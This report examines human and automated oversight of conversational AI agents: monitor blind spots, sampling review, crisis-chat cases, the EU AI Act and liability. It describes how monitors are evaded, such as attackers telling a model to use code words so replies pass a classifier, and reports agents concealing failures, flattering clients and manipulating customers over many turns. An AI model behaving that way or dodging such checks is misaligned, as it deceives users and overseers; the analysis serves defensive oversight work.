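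On a test of such combinations, AudioGuard got both the voice and the words right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for Google's Gemini 3 and 29% for OpenAI's GPT-Audio. The researchers built the test themselves and kept unsafe examples that a transcript-only check had passed, so the margin probably overstates AudioGuard's advantage in everyday use. They also tested it on clips, not live calls. Its ability to recognise a scream is little evidence that it would notice quiet despair.

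Good behaviour in text may not carry over to speech either. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) points out that a written reply to someone in distress can acknowledge the feeling, name the risk, say who is at fault and tell the person what to do. A listener can't skim, so a model that answers aloud may have to leave some of that out. A monitor that looks for harmful sentences wouldn't detect these omissions.

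Some harm also builds up over many turns. An agent might make ten polite remarks that together press a hesitant customer to keep his contract, though none breaks a rule. A monitor that judges each reply on its own would pass all ten. Cunningham and colleagues found a related weakness in older classifiers, which checked the request and the reply separately. Attackers could tell the model to use code words, such as "food flavoring" for a chemical, so that the reply looked harmless. Checking each reply together with the request cut the rate of serious weaknesses by about half, although that estimate rests on only 13 discoveries for the older design and two for the newer one.

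Emotional dependence on an AI is a slow harm of this kind. On tests for it, GPT-Live-1 improved from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on real ones, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. OpenAI notes that the real prompts often involve longer histories and subtler failures. It is adding longer-term measurement of emotional reliance to its live checks.

The agent and the monitor can also make the same mistake. If both take the return limit from last year's policy, the monitor will approve "thirty days" on every call, and adding a third model that reads the same policy won't help. A refund rule fails the same way if somebody typed thirty days into it.

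Giving monitors different evidence helps more than adding models. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers' scores on the same attacks, two separately trained language models agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with one of them. Combining the probe with a language model stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. For the broadband company, this suggests pairing a monitor that reads the transcript with a rule that uses dates from the customer's account and a limit from a policy that a person has checked.

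All of this may get harder as agents become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make frontier AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Is this still human oversight?

One view is that people stay in control by setting the rules. When a bank limits cash withdrawals to $500 a day, a person has chosen the limit, and the cash machine applies it more consistently than a clerk would. Baum and colleagues' argument about the AI secretary supports this view, because they count setting limits in advance as part of overseeing it. On this view, requiring a person to watch each call would add a weaker check, because she would usually be reading another conversation.

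The opposing view is that people now only write the rules and leave the judgement to software. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as people monitoring a system and intervening, and here software does both. Software can apply a withdrawal limit without interpreting it, but it has to interpret a rule against "unsafe advice" for every sentence it checks, and the people who wrote the rule don't see how it does that.

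The Qwen team's experience supports this. When they changed the mix of safe and unsafe examples in the training data, the monitor classified borderline cases differently, though the written policy had stayed the same. They used this effect to label such cases "controversial" and let each company choose whether to block them. In a monitor without that option, the training data would have determined how those cases were classified, without anyone making that choice.

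Each view is right about a different kind of monitor. Someone who writes the rule "no refund after fourteen days" has decided the billing call in advance, and can check afterwards that the software applied the rule. With a classifier that judges speech, people set the policy but leave the software to decide how it applies to each case. It is reasonable to call that human oversight only if people have tested the classifier enough to know how it decides and have the authority to change it.

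The tests have to cover the whole system. During Sharma and colleagues' trial, a fault in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. In a voice call, 128 tokens would take nearly 40 seconds to read aloud. A call centre should play recorded calls with planted mistakes through its actual phone system, and measure how many of the mistakes the monitor catches and what the customer would hear before it acts.

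The company should also run the monitor silently on real calls before letting it interrupt anyone. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month to get their figure of 0.05%. A silent run reveals false alarms but not misses, so people also need to read some of the calls the monitor passed. The company has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the policy, the agent or the monitor. *Technical primer* (2026), also from the UK's AISI, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

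Authority means that a named person can change a rule or threshold, overrule the monitor in a particular case, and stop the agent from taking calls. AudioGuard makes this easier by showing which rule a clip triggered and letting its operators change the rules and thresholds without retraining the models. A company that rents both its agent and its monitor might have to ask the vendor for such changes and wait. The person also needs some independence, because a manager whose bonus depends on how few calls reach human staff has a reason to set the threshold too high.

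OpenAI gives people this kind of authority in one area. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when its systems detect a user who is planning to harm others, a small trained team reviews the conversation and can ban the account or, if the threat is imminent, refer the case to the police. People make the judgement in those cases, but they see only what the software sends them, so they can't act on a threat it fails to detect.

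## What can review after the conversation achieve?

Review after a call can fix many of the problems that arise in ordinary customer service, and it can stop an agent from repeating a mistake on thousands of later calls. It can't protect the first people a fault affects, so it is a reasonable main safeguard for router refunds but a poor one for conversations about suicide.

Suppose a reviewer reads the transcript of the billing call that evening and spots "thirty days". She has several options:

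- Correct the record, so that the notes on the customer's account no longer say he met the deadline.
- Compensate him, perhaps by letting him keep the $120 because the agent promised it.
- Contact him to explain the real limit before he relies on the wrong one again.
- Change the agent by giving it the current policy.
- Shut the agent down, or stop it from discussing returns, until engineers have found the fault.

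The reviewer can also find earlier cases of the same mistake. Once she knows that the agent has been saying "thirty days", software can search every stored transcript for the phrase, and the company can write to everyone who heard it. A supervisor who catches the mistake live helps one customer, unless she reports it and somebody runs that search.

### Which harms can wait

How much a reviewer can achieve depends on whether anyone can still undo the harm when she finds it.

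| What the agent did | What a reviewer can still do | When it becomes too late to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted a wrong price or return limit | Correct it or honour it | When the customer acts on it, perhaps days later |
| Started a wrong refund | Cancel it | When the money leaves the bank, though the company can ask for it back |
| Gave wrong advice about medication | Contact the patient | Possibly at the next dose |
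| Revealed a password | Have the owner change it | When somebody uses it, perhaps within minutes |
| Revealed a home address or a diagnosis | Warn the person concerned | Immediately |
| Encouraged self-harm | Contact the person or someone close to them | Unpredictable, possibly within minutes |

Disclosed secrets can need very different responses. Changing a leaked password makes the old one useless, but a patient's diagnosis can't be changed to undo a leak. Even the harms near the top of the table become harder to undo with time. If the customer with the router has told his bank to drop a dispute because the agent promised him a refund, a later letter explaining the fourteen-day limit will still leave him worse off than before he called.

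Software engineers can restore an AI agent to an earlier saved state, but this would often not be enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together, mostly on difficult questions. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't reverse its outside effects, and an agent restored to a point before it made a payment may make that payment again.

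These were not customer conversations, and an AI model did the classifying, so the exact split may not carry over. But the billing call has the same problem, because rewinding the agent to the start of the call would not help while its instructions still contained the wrong limit.

### How many callers a fault reaches first

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 calls a day, a fault affects one call in 1,000, and reviewers read a random 2% of the calls, or 2,000. The reviewers have about an 86% chance (1 − 0.999^2000) of reading at least one affected call that day. By the end of the day, the fault has affected about 100 callers.

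If each transcript takes five minutes to read, this work requires 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Supervising the same calls live at a ratio of 1:12 would require about 139 people.

Reviewers will take longer to find a rarer fault, but on average it won't affect more people before they do. Each affected call has a one-in-fifty chance of being sampled, so the fault affects an average of 50 callers by the time reviewers read one of their calls. The next table assumes that calls arrive evenly around the clock and that reviewers read the sampled calls immediately.

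| Share of calls affected | Callers affected per day | Chance of seeing a case on the first day | Average time until a reviewer sees one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | Almost certain | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 86% | Half a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 18% | 5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2% | 50 days |

A company can use this to choose its sample size. Fifty wrong refunds of $120 cost $6,000, and for many companies reviewing more calls would cost more than that. If the fault could kill someone, 50 is far too many. Reviewing 10% of calls would cost five times as much and reduce the average to ten, which is still too many.

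All these figures hold only if reviewers notice the fault when they see it. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule about what to count. If reviewers caught the "thirty days" error at the same rate, their chance of catching it on the first day would fall from 86% to 46%, and the average number of affected callers would rise from 50 to about 160. Putting the current return limit beside the transcript would probably help more than hiring extra reviewers.

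Someone then has to fix the fault. In the example, each further day of waiting for a repair adds another 100 callers.

### Random calls or suspicious ones

Reviewers can read conversations at random or start with those that a monitor has flagged as suspicious. Grow Therapy, an American mental health company, does both. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes about 350,000 conversations that the company's clients had with an AI coach between therapy sessions over ten months. A language model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read some of them, giving priority to those in which a separate live safety monitor flagged a concern. They also read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

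The clinicians judged conversations that the scoring model had flagged to be of lower quality about four times as often as the rest. That makes the flags useful, but it doesn't make the unflagged conversations safe to ignore. If the model flagged 10% of conversations, the other 90% would still contain more than two thirds of the poor ones. (Scult and colleagues don't give the share that it flagged.)

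The same fourfold difference would help the reviewers at the call centre. If a monitor flagged 10% of the calls and these were four times as likely as the rest to contain the fault, 2,000 flagged calls would include about six cases, compared with two in a random 2,000. But this works only for problems that the monitor can recognise. If it doesn't have the correct return limit, reviewers who read only flagged calls might never see "thirty days".

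They could split each day's review between 1,000 random calls and 1,000 flagged ones, which would give them a 63% chance of seeing an unflagged fault of this size on the first day and an 86% chance by the end of the second. So the split adds about a day to finding faults the monitor can't detect, but speeds up finding those it can. Only the random half can show how often problems occur and what share of them the monitor misses.

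Grow Therapy's clinicians found two faults that would have been hard to recognise from a single conversation. First, the safety monitor was interrupting people who described panic-like symptoms and directing them to crisis services they didn't need, so the company adjusted the monitor's thresholds. Second, the coach tended to take the client's side in arguments with other people. The company traced this partly to how much earlier conversation the coach could draw on, because it increasingly adopted the client's view over many turns, and engineers shortened that memory.

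A supervisor could have interrupted one panic call or one flattering reply, but the fault would have continued in other conversations. Scult and colleagues report that both changes worked and that the first didn't reduce the detection of genuine clinical concern. They give no before-and-after figures for either change, and they don't say how long the faults had lasted or how quickly the company fixed them. Three of the five researchers work for Grow Therapy, and the other two advise it or collaborate with it.

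### Therabot's corrections

Researchers at Dartmouth College had staff check every reply from Therabot, a therapy chatbot. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested it on adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 people to receive access to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The trial's main phase lasted four weeks.

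Staff intervened 28 times. In 15 cases they responded to safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. In the other 13 they corrected inappropriate messages from Therabot, such as medical advice.

Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 27,000 in total. If Therabot replied once to each message, the staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. That is a low rate for an early system in a sensitive field if the staff noticed most of the bad replies, but nobody seems to have tested whether they did. At that rate, a reviewer who checked 200 replies a day would find one to correct every two working weeks, and people's attention fades in work like that.

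Accounts of the trial disagree about when messages were checked. *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a New York Times article in The Star, reports that a person reviewed every message before the participant received it. The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a detailed summary of the paper, describes the supervision as "post-transmission" and says staff contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. The second account is more plausible because staff would not have needed to correct a reply they had already stopped. Participants also wrote to Therabot in the middle of the night, when approving replies in advance would have required a night shift.

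Neither the trial's abstract nor that summary gives the time between a bad reply and its correction. That delay matters because a participant who asks at 2 a.m. whether to take another tablet may act on the answer long before staff read it in the morning.

Hepburn explains in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that the team used a classifier to look for signs of crisis during the chat, rather than relying on someone to read the transcript later. When it found them, the participant saw a button that connected them to emergency services or a crisis line, and a member of the care team called or texted. Therabot kept talking in the meantime, even if the participant refused further help. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, told Hepburn that he would much rather people continued with something they were already willing to use.

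That design suits a chatbot that handles crises well, but it could be dangerous with one that makes them worse. At higher levels of concern, Grow Therapy's software instead pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Neither team's results show which design is safer.

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of the research, describes Therabot's human oversight as the most rigorous among the systems it covers. It finds that most of the other studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot.

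Other trials have set deadlines or reported how long review took. Doctors had fifteen minutes to rate each of Mo's replies. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed all the alerts within two hours and concluded that none required them to contact the participant. The pilot shows that a small team can answer alerts fairly promptly, but because there were no emergencies, it couldn't test whether two hours was soon enough.

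### Flagged chats at ChatGPT's scale

No company could have clinicians read every reply to hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI has software choose which conversations people review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when a conversation is flagged for possible violence, staff read it in context, including any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. The threshold for notifying the police is an "imminent and credible" risk to other people.

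Reviewers who read conversations afterwards can see patterns across them that a supervisor following a single live chat can't. OpenAI points out that a message can look harmless by itself but worrying as part of a longer pattern, which sometimes runs across several conversations.

For users who may harm themselves, OpenAI can also alert somebody they know. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may receive a notification if the software and human reviewers both find signs of acute distress. They don't get access to the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extends the idea to adults, who can nominate one person in advance:

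1. The software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the trusted contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
3. A small team of trained reviewers reads the situation.
4. If they agree that it looks serious, the contact receives a brief message with the general reason for concern and advice on how to talk about it, but no transcript.

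OpenAI says it strives to complete the review in under an hour, but it doesn't report how often it meets that target. An hour is quick for someone who has been getting worse for several days, but it may be far too slow for someone in danger now. That is presumably why ChatGPT doesn't wait for the reviewers before showing helplines and encouraging the user to reach out. The contact also has to see the message and act on it.

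Human review makes sense here because a false alarm can do harm. Telling a man's sister that he may be suicidal when he was writing a short story would embarrass him, and might put him off confiding in anyone. But the hour reviewers take to prevent this also delays every justified warning.

A random sample would reveal some of the people the software misses, as it does at Grow Therapy, but strangers would have to read the private conversations of users who had given no cause for concern. A broadband company can reasonably review a few thousand calls about routers. The case for random review is weaker when conversations are intimate, even though missing someone is more harmful. A company could reduce the intrusion by asking users for permission or removing names, but volunteers may differ from the people it most needs to find.

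Outsiders can't yet judge how well OpenAI's process works. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for that figure. It works out at a little over two referrals a day, but nobody can say whether that is too few or too many without knowing how many conversations reviewers read, how long they took and how many referrals the police found justified. OpenAI would need to include those numbers in the Community Safety Report that, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*, it plans to publish in 2027.

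Even less is public about Anthropic. Brinsa, a consultant, says in the blog post *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that the company reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so.

### When a flag did not bring help

In February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI knew of her account before the shooting.

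In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy confirmed that the company's software had detected the account in June 2025 and that people had then reviewed it (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers banned the user for breaking the rules. They also considered telling the police, but decided that they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold at the time. Global News reports that OpenAI told the police about the account only after the shooting.

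Other claims are less certain. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm, so it isn't a neutral source. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that it failed to notify the authorities.

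Faster review would have made little difference in this case. The software flagged the conversations, people read them, and someone could still have acted in the roughly eight months before the shooting. If anything failed, it was the decision about what to do next. O'Leary says that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that the company would now refer the same account to the police. Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting.

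The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Banning a dangerous user protects the service from misuse for a while, but it doesn't protect the people the user might hurt unless someone contacts the user or the authorities. It may also stop the company from seeing what the user is planning.

A lower threshold would also do harm. The police would visit more people who had written something frightening but meant nothing by it, and some users would stop talking about violent thoughts that they wanted help with. How many such visits are worth one prevented attack is as much a political question as a technical one, and at present a private company mostly decides it.

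In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. If the allegation is right, the failure came earlier than in the Tumbler Ridge case, because the software's warnings didn't lead to effective help. Human reviewers can correct a monitor's mistakes or act on its correct flags only if those flags reach them.

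### Can later review replace live oversight?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people need to assess an agent while it is working. Testing before release can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, and reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch the errors that remain. An agent's wrong actions can have harmful or irreversible consequences.

The point about irreversible consequences is hard to answer, as the last rows of the harm table show. The point about outputs is narrower than it first appears, because a reviewer can read the log of the agent's actions and the account data it retrieved, as well as what it told the customer. On the billing call, the transcript contains a confident statement about thirty days, while the log shows that the router arrived on day twenty. The paper recommends audits that compare an agent's summary of its work with the raw log, because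 some agents conceal their failures.

Wang, Wen and colleagues studied failed runs and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, none of the agents acted on it. An independent check during the run might therefore have prevented many failures. A later reviewer could also find the evidence, since it stayed in the record, and would have more time to look.

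Defenders of later review can reply that it may protect more people than live supervision. Suppose the fault that affects 100 callers a day would otherwise last a month and reach 3,000 people. Live supervisors at 1:12 can hear about 5% of each call. If they correct every mistake they hear but report none of them, about 2,850 callers will still end the call with the wrong limit. Reviewers who read 2% of the calls at the end of each day would find the fault after slightly more than a day on average. If engineers then needed one more day to repair it, the fault would reach a little over 200 people, whom the company could identify from the transcripts and contact.

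This comparison is unfair to the supervisors because it assumes they don't report what they hear. If they did, the engineers could start repairing the agent even sooner, since the supervisors together would hear more of the day's mistakes than the reviewers would read. The large saving comes from repairing the agent, whoever finds the fault. The main advantage of later review is that finding the fault takes 21 people instead of 139. It also gives those people time to look up the policy.

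The reply also depends on the same fault affecting many callers. If each conversation goes wrong for a different reason, fixing one cause does little for the next caller, and a supervisor who steps in to correct a few conversations a day may achieve more. Both faults Grow Therapy discovered were shared, but two examples from one company don't show how common shared faults are.

Review after the conversation is not enough when the harm can't be undone. If an agent encouraged two hundred people to hurt themselves, supervisors who heard one such remark in twenty would prevent little of the harm. A company facing this risk has to restrict what the agent may discuss or use a monitor that can stop it immediately, and use later review to find where those protections fail.

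For other harms, a company could run an experiment to compare live supervision with later review. It would give live supervisors one copy of an agent and later reviewers another, with the same number of paid hours for each team. The copies would need to be separate because otherwise a repair prompted by one team would also help the other team's callers. The company would plant the same harmless faults in both copies, such as a wrong opening time for a shop. Some faults would recur across many calls and others would occur only once. The company would count how many callers never received a correction, or received it only after they had acted on the mistake.

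Companies that already review conversations could publish part of the answer without running an experiment. For each fault, they would need to report when the first affected conversation took place, when someone noticed the fault, when they repaired it, and how many people they reached in time.

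## What does the law require, and who answers when oversight fails?

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some conversational agents from December 2027, but not of ordinary customer service agents. For most agents, the main duty is to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. If an agent misleads a customer, the company will probably be held responsible, whether or not anyone was supervising the call.

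### Which agents count as high-risk

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use on a fixed list, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of the listed uses. In this table, the credit and refund rows apply the Commission's reasoning to the broadband company, and the other rows are the Commission's own examples.

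| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that judges how urgently someone needs emergency mental health care | Yes |
| Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency | Yes |
| Software that scores job applicants' spoken answers | Yes |
| Software that listens for anger in a customer's voice | Yes |
| An agent that scores new customers' credit before offering them a broadband contract | Yes |
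| An agent that books medical appointments | Not under the rules on emergency calls |
| An agent that handles router refunds | Probably not |

Under the row about anger, the agent on the billing call probably isn't high-risk, but a monitor that listens to the customer's tone of voice to decide when to bring in a human would be. A monitor that only reads the transcript should fall outside this category, which covers emotions inferred from biometric data such as the voice. A company could therefore have a legal reason to prefer a transcript-only monitor, even though it can't tell a cheerful "I'm fine" from a tearful one.

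Adding a supervisor doesn't take an agent out of the high-risk class, because the classification depends on what the agent is for. A vendor also can't rely on terms of service that rule out high-risk uses if its marketing promotes those uses. If the broadband company bought an ordinary service agent and then used it to score customers' credit, the company could take on the provider's legal duties.

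The list includes emergency triage but not companionship, so a companion app may fall outside Article 14 even though some of its users talk to it about suicide.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

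Agents outside the high-risk class mainly face the disclosure rules in Article 50. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, these cover chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents that deal directly with people, but not simple rule-based replies. Providers needn't tell people they are dealing with an AI when that is already obvious, but Covington, another law firm, notes that under the Commission's draft guidance it isn't necessarily obvious that a helpdesk chatbot is an AI. The customer with the router would therefore learn that he was talking to an AI, but he would still have no reason to doubt the thirty days.

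### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before then, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers of older systems must also mark synthetic speech as AI-generated in a form that software can detect |
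| 2 December 2027 | Article 14, for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14, for products such as medical devices |

In December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone. Once it applies, it will cover a system already on the market only if the provider significantly changes the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A crisis chatbot launched in November 2027 could therefore operate for some time without meeting the oversight rules. Vendors update their agents often, so this exemption may not last long, but that depends on which updates count as significant.

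Companies also have little official help with what Article 14 means in practice. The amended Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on it, but the Omnibus sets no deadline. In May 2026, the Commission still described its guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements as future work.

### Applying Article 14 to a live conversation

Suppose a mental health service uses an agent to judge how urgently people need help, and one supervisor is responsible for twelve of its conversations. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the amended text, says that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the supervisor to:

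- understand what the agent can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the agent's output correctly;
- decide not to use the agent, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the agent with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve a reply before the agent sends it. With remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, by contrast, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers set no similar rule for crisis conversations, and required only that oversight suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

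The law also refers to the period in which the *system* is in use, not to each conversation. A company could argue that it complies by watching a sample of live chats and the alerts from the rest. That seems a fair reading for an agent that makes few serious mistakes. It would be much harder to defend if people in immediate danger were receiving bad advice in chats that nobody opened. Reading all the transcripts the next morning would be even harder to reconcile with oversight during use.

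The duty to keep supervisors aware of automation bias offers limited protection, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training doesn't prevent the bias. A supervisor who knows about it might still trust a monitor that raises no alert. The Act singles out systems that advise people who then make a decision, but in a live conversation the agent has usually spoken before the supervisor decides.

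The Act's introductory notes, called recitals, allow for software to do part of the oversight. The recital on human oversight, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, refers to built-in constraints that the system can't override. A rule that always passes certain messages to a person would fit that description. So would the rule that blocks refunds more than fourteen days after a contract ends, if refunds were high-risk.

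### What a stop button leaves open

A stop button would meet the last requirement on the list if it halted the agent in a safe state. A factory machine is usually safe when it stands still, but someone who has just written that they want to die may be in more danger if the chat suddenly goes quiet. In a crisis service, a safe stop has to pass the conversation to a person or at least show the user where to get help immediately.

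The supervisor can do that for one user. If a fault affects all twelve conversations and she stops them all, eleven people must wait while she replies to one. If she stops only one, the agent will keep giving the other eleven the same bad advice. The service needs one button that stops a single conversation, another that stops the whole agent, and enough people on call to use the second safely. Without those people, she might reasonably hesitate to stop the whole agent.

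She also has to know when to press the button. Having one does not help her monitor the agent and detect problems, which is the first requirement. If these chats needed her as often and for as long as the calls in the earlier staffing example, she would have about 25 seconds for each chat. The Act sets no supervision ratio or response time, so a regulator who thought twelve conversations were too many would have to prove that nobody could oversee them effectively. Evidence of which problems supervisors catch would settle this much better than a photograph of the button.

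### Laws that don't require a supervisor

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract, if the person explicitly consents or if another law allows it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can put their case, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

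The human can step in after the conversation, which suits an agent that talks faster than anyone can check. But a wrong statement usually isn't a decision, and a $120 refund is probably too small to qualify. The customer would have a much better case if the agent ended his contract.

Article 22 of the GDPR still applies when a human's approval is only a token one. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A worker who approves whatever the agent recommends would be in a similar position to that lender. The Commission has proposed making the contract exception easier to use. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the GDPR amendments were separate from the Omnibus that became law and were still under negotiation.

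California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Bots used only for customer service are exempt.

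The law doesn't require a person to watch the chats, which is realistic because software can show a helpline number within a second, at any hour and to any number of users. But an operator can make the referral and still fail to help if the user ignores it and the chatbot carries on as before. The annual number of referrals won't show how many people the software missed or what happened to those it found.

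Other rules, proposed or in force, let customers ask for a human. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill that US Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would require companies to disclose when a caller is dealing with AI and to transfer the caller to a person in the United States on request. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The EU already has a narrower right under Directive 2023/2673. Since June 2026, consumers who buy financial services online have been able to ask for a person if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool.

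A right to be transferred to a human is valuable when the customer knows that the agent has misunderstood him, which monitors often miss. It doesn't help with errors he has no reason to suspect. Its value also depends on staffing, since it does little good if he has to wait an hour.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy.

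In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues note in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

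This small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would be easy to apply to a phone call. The reasoning didn't depend on whether an employee had been watching the chat. A company therefore can't expect to escape liability by leaving its agent unsupervised, or by saying the supervisor was busy with another customer.

The customer on the billing call has a weaker claim than Moffatt did. He had already posted the router when the agent told him about the thirty days, so the wrong limit didn't cause him to miss the real one. If the company cancelled the refund, he would have to show that he lost something by relying on the promise, for example because he had dropped his dispute with the bank. A customer who asked about the limit before posting the router on day twenty would have a claim much closer to Moffatt's.

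Phone customers could also have trouble proving what they were told. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but phone customers normally have only their memory, while the company has the recording.

The company might try to recover its loss from the vendor that supplied the agent. Vendors can also face claims directly. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which an American court let a job applicant pursue a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employers' legal agent. They also argue that a company can't defend itself by saying it didn't expect its AI to make a particular mistake. In negligence law, it's enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and the many published incidents make it foreseeable.

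Some researchers warn of a "legal attribution gap", in which nobody can readily tell which person or company is responsible for what an AI agent did. They propose a register that ties each agent to a legal person. The gap is most serious when agents from several organisations act together. On the billing call, the customer knows which company he rang, so identifying the responsible company is easier than preventing the mistake.

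### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because an official who would otherwise have to defend a faulty algorithm can point to the human who is supposed to correct it.

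A crisis service could use Article 14 in this way. If asked whether its agent is safe enough to talk to suicidal people, it could answer that a trained supervisor oversees every conversation and can stop the agent at any time. Both statements might be true even if the supervisor misses nearly all of the agent's mistakes.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator can take the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A light on their control panel had gone out when the system signaled a valve to close, so they thought the valve had closed when it was stuck open.

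A reassuring badge on the billing call's card could mislead the supervisor in the same way if it means only that the monitor found no problems in the few things it checks. Afterwards, the log would show that the call was on her screen and that she did nothing. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that if the system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. If those instructions told her to monitor all calls carefully, she was almost certainly already failing to follow them before the customer called.

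*Moffatt* makes the company compensate the customer, but it doesn't stop the company from disciplining her or telling reporters that the cause was human error. Elish's work shows that investigators should ask what the operator could have seen and done. It can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly, because Elish studied a few well-known accidents.

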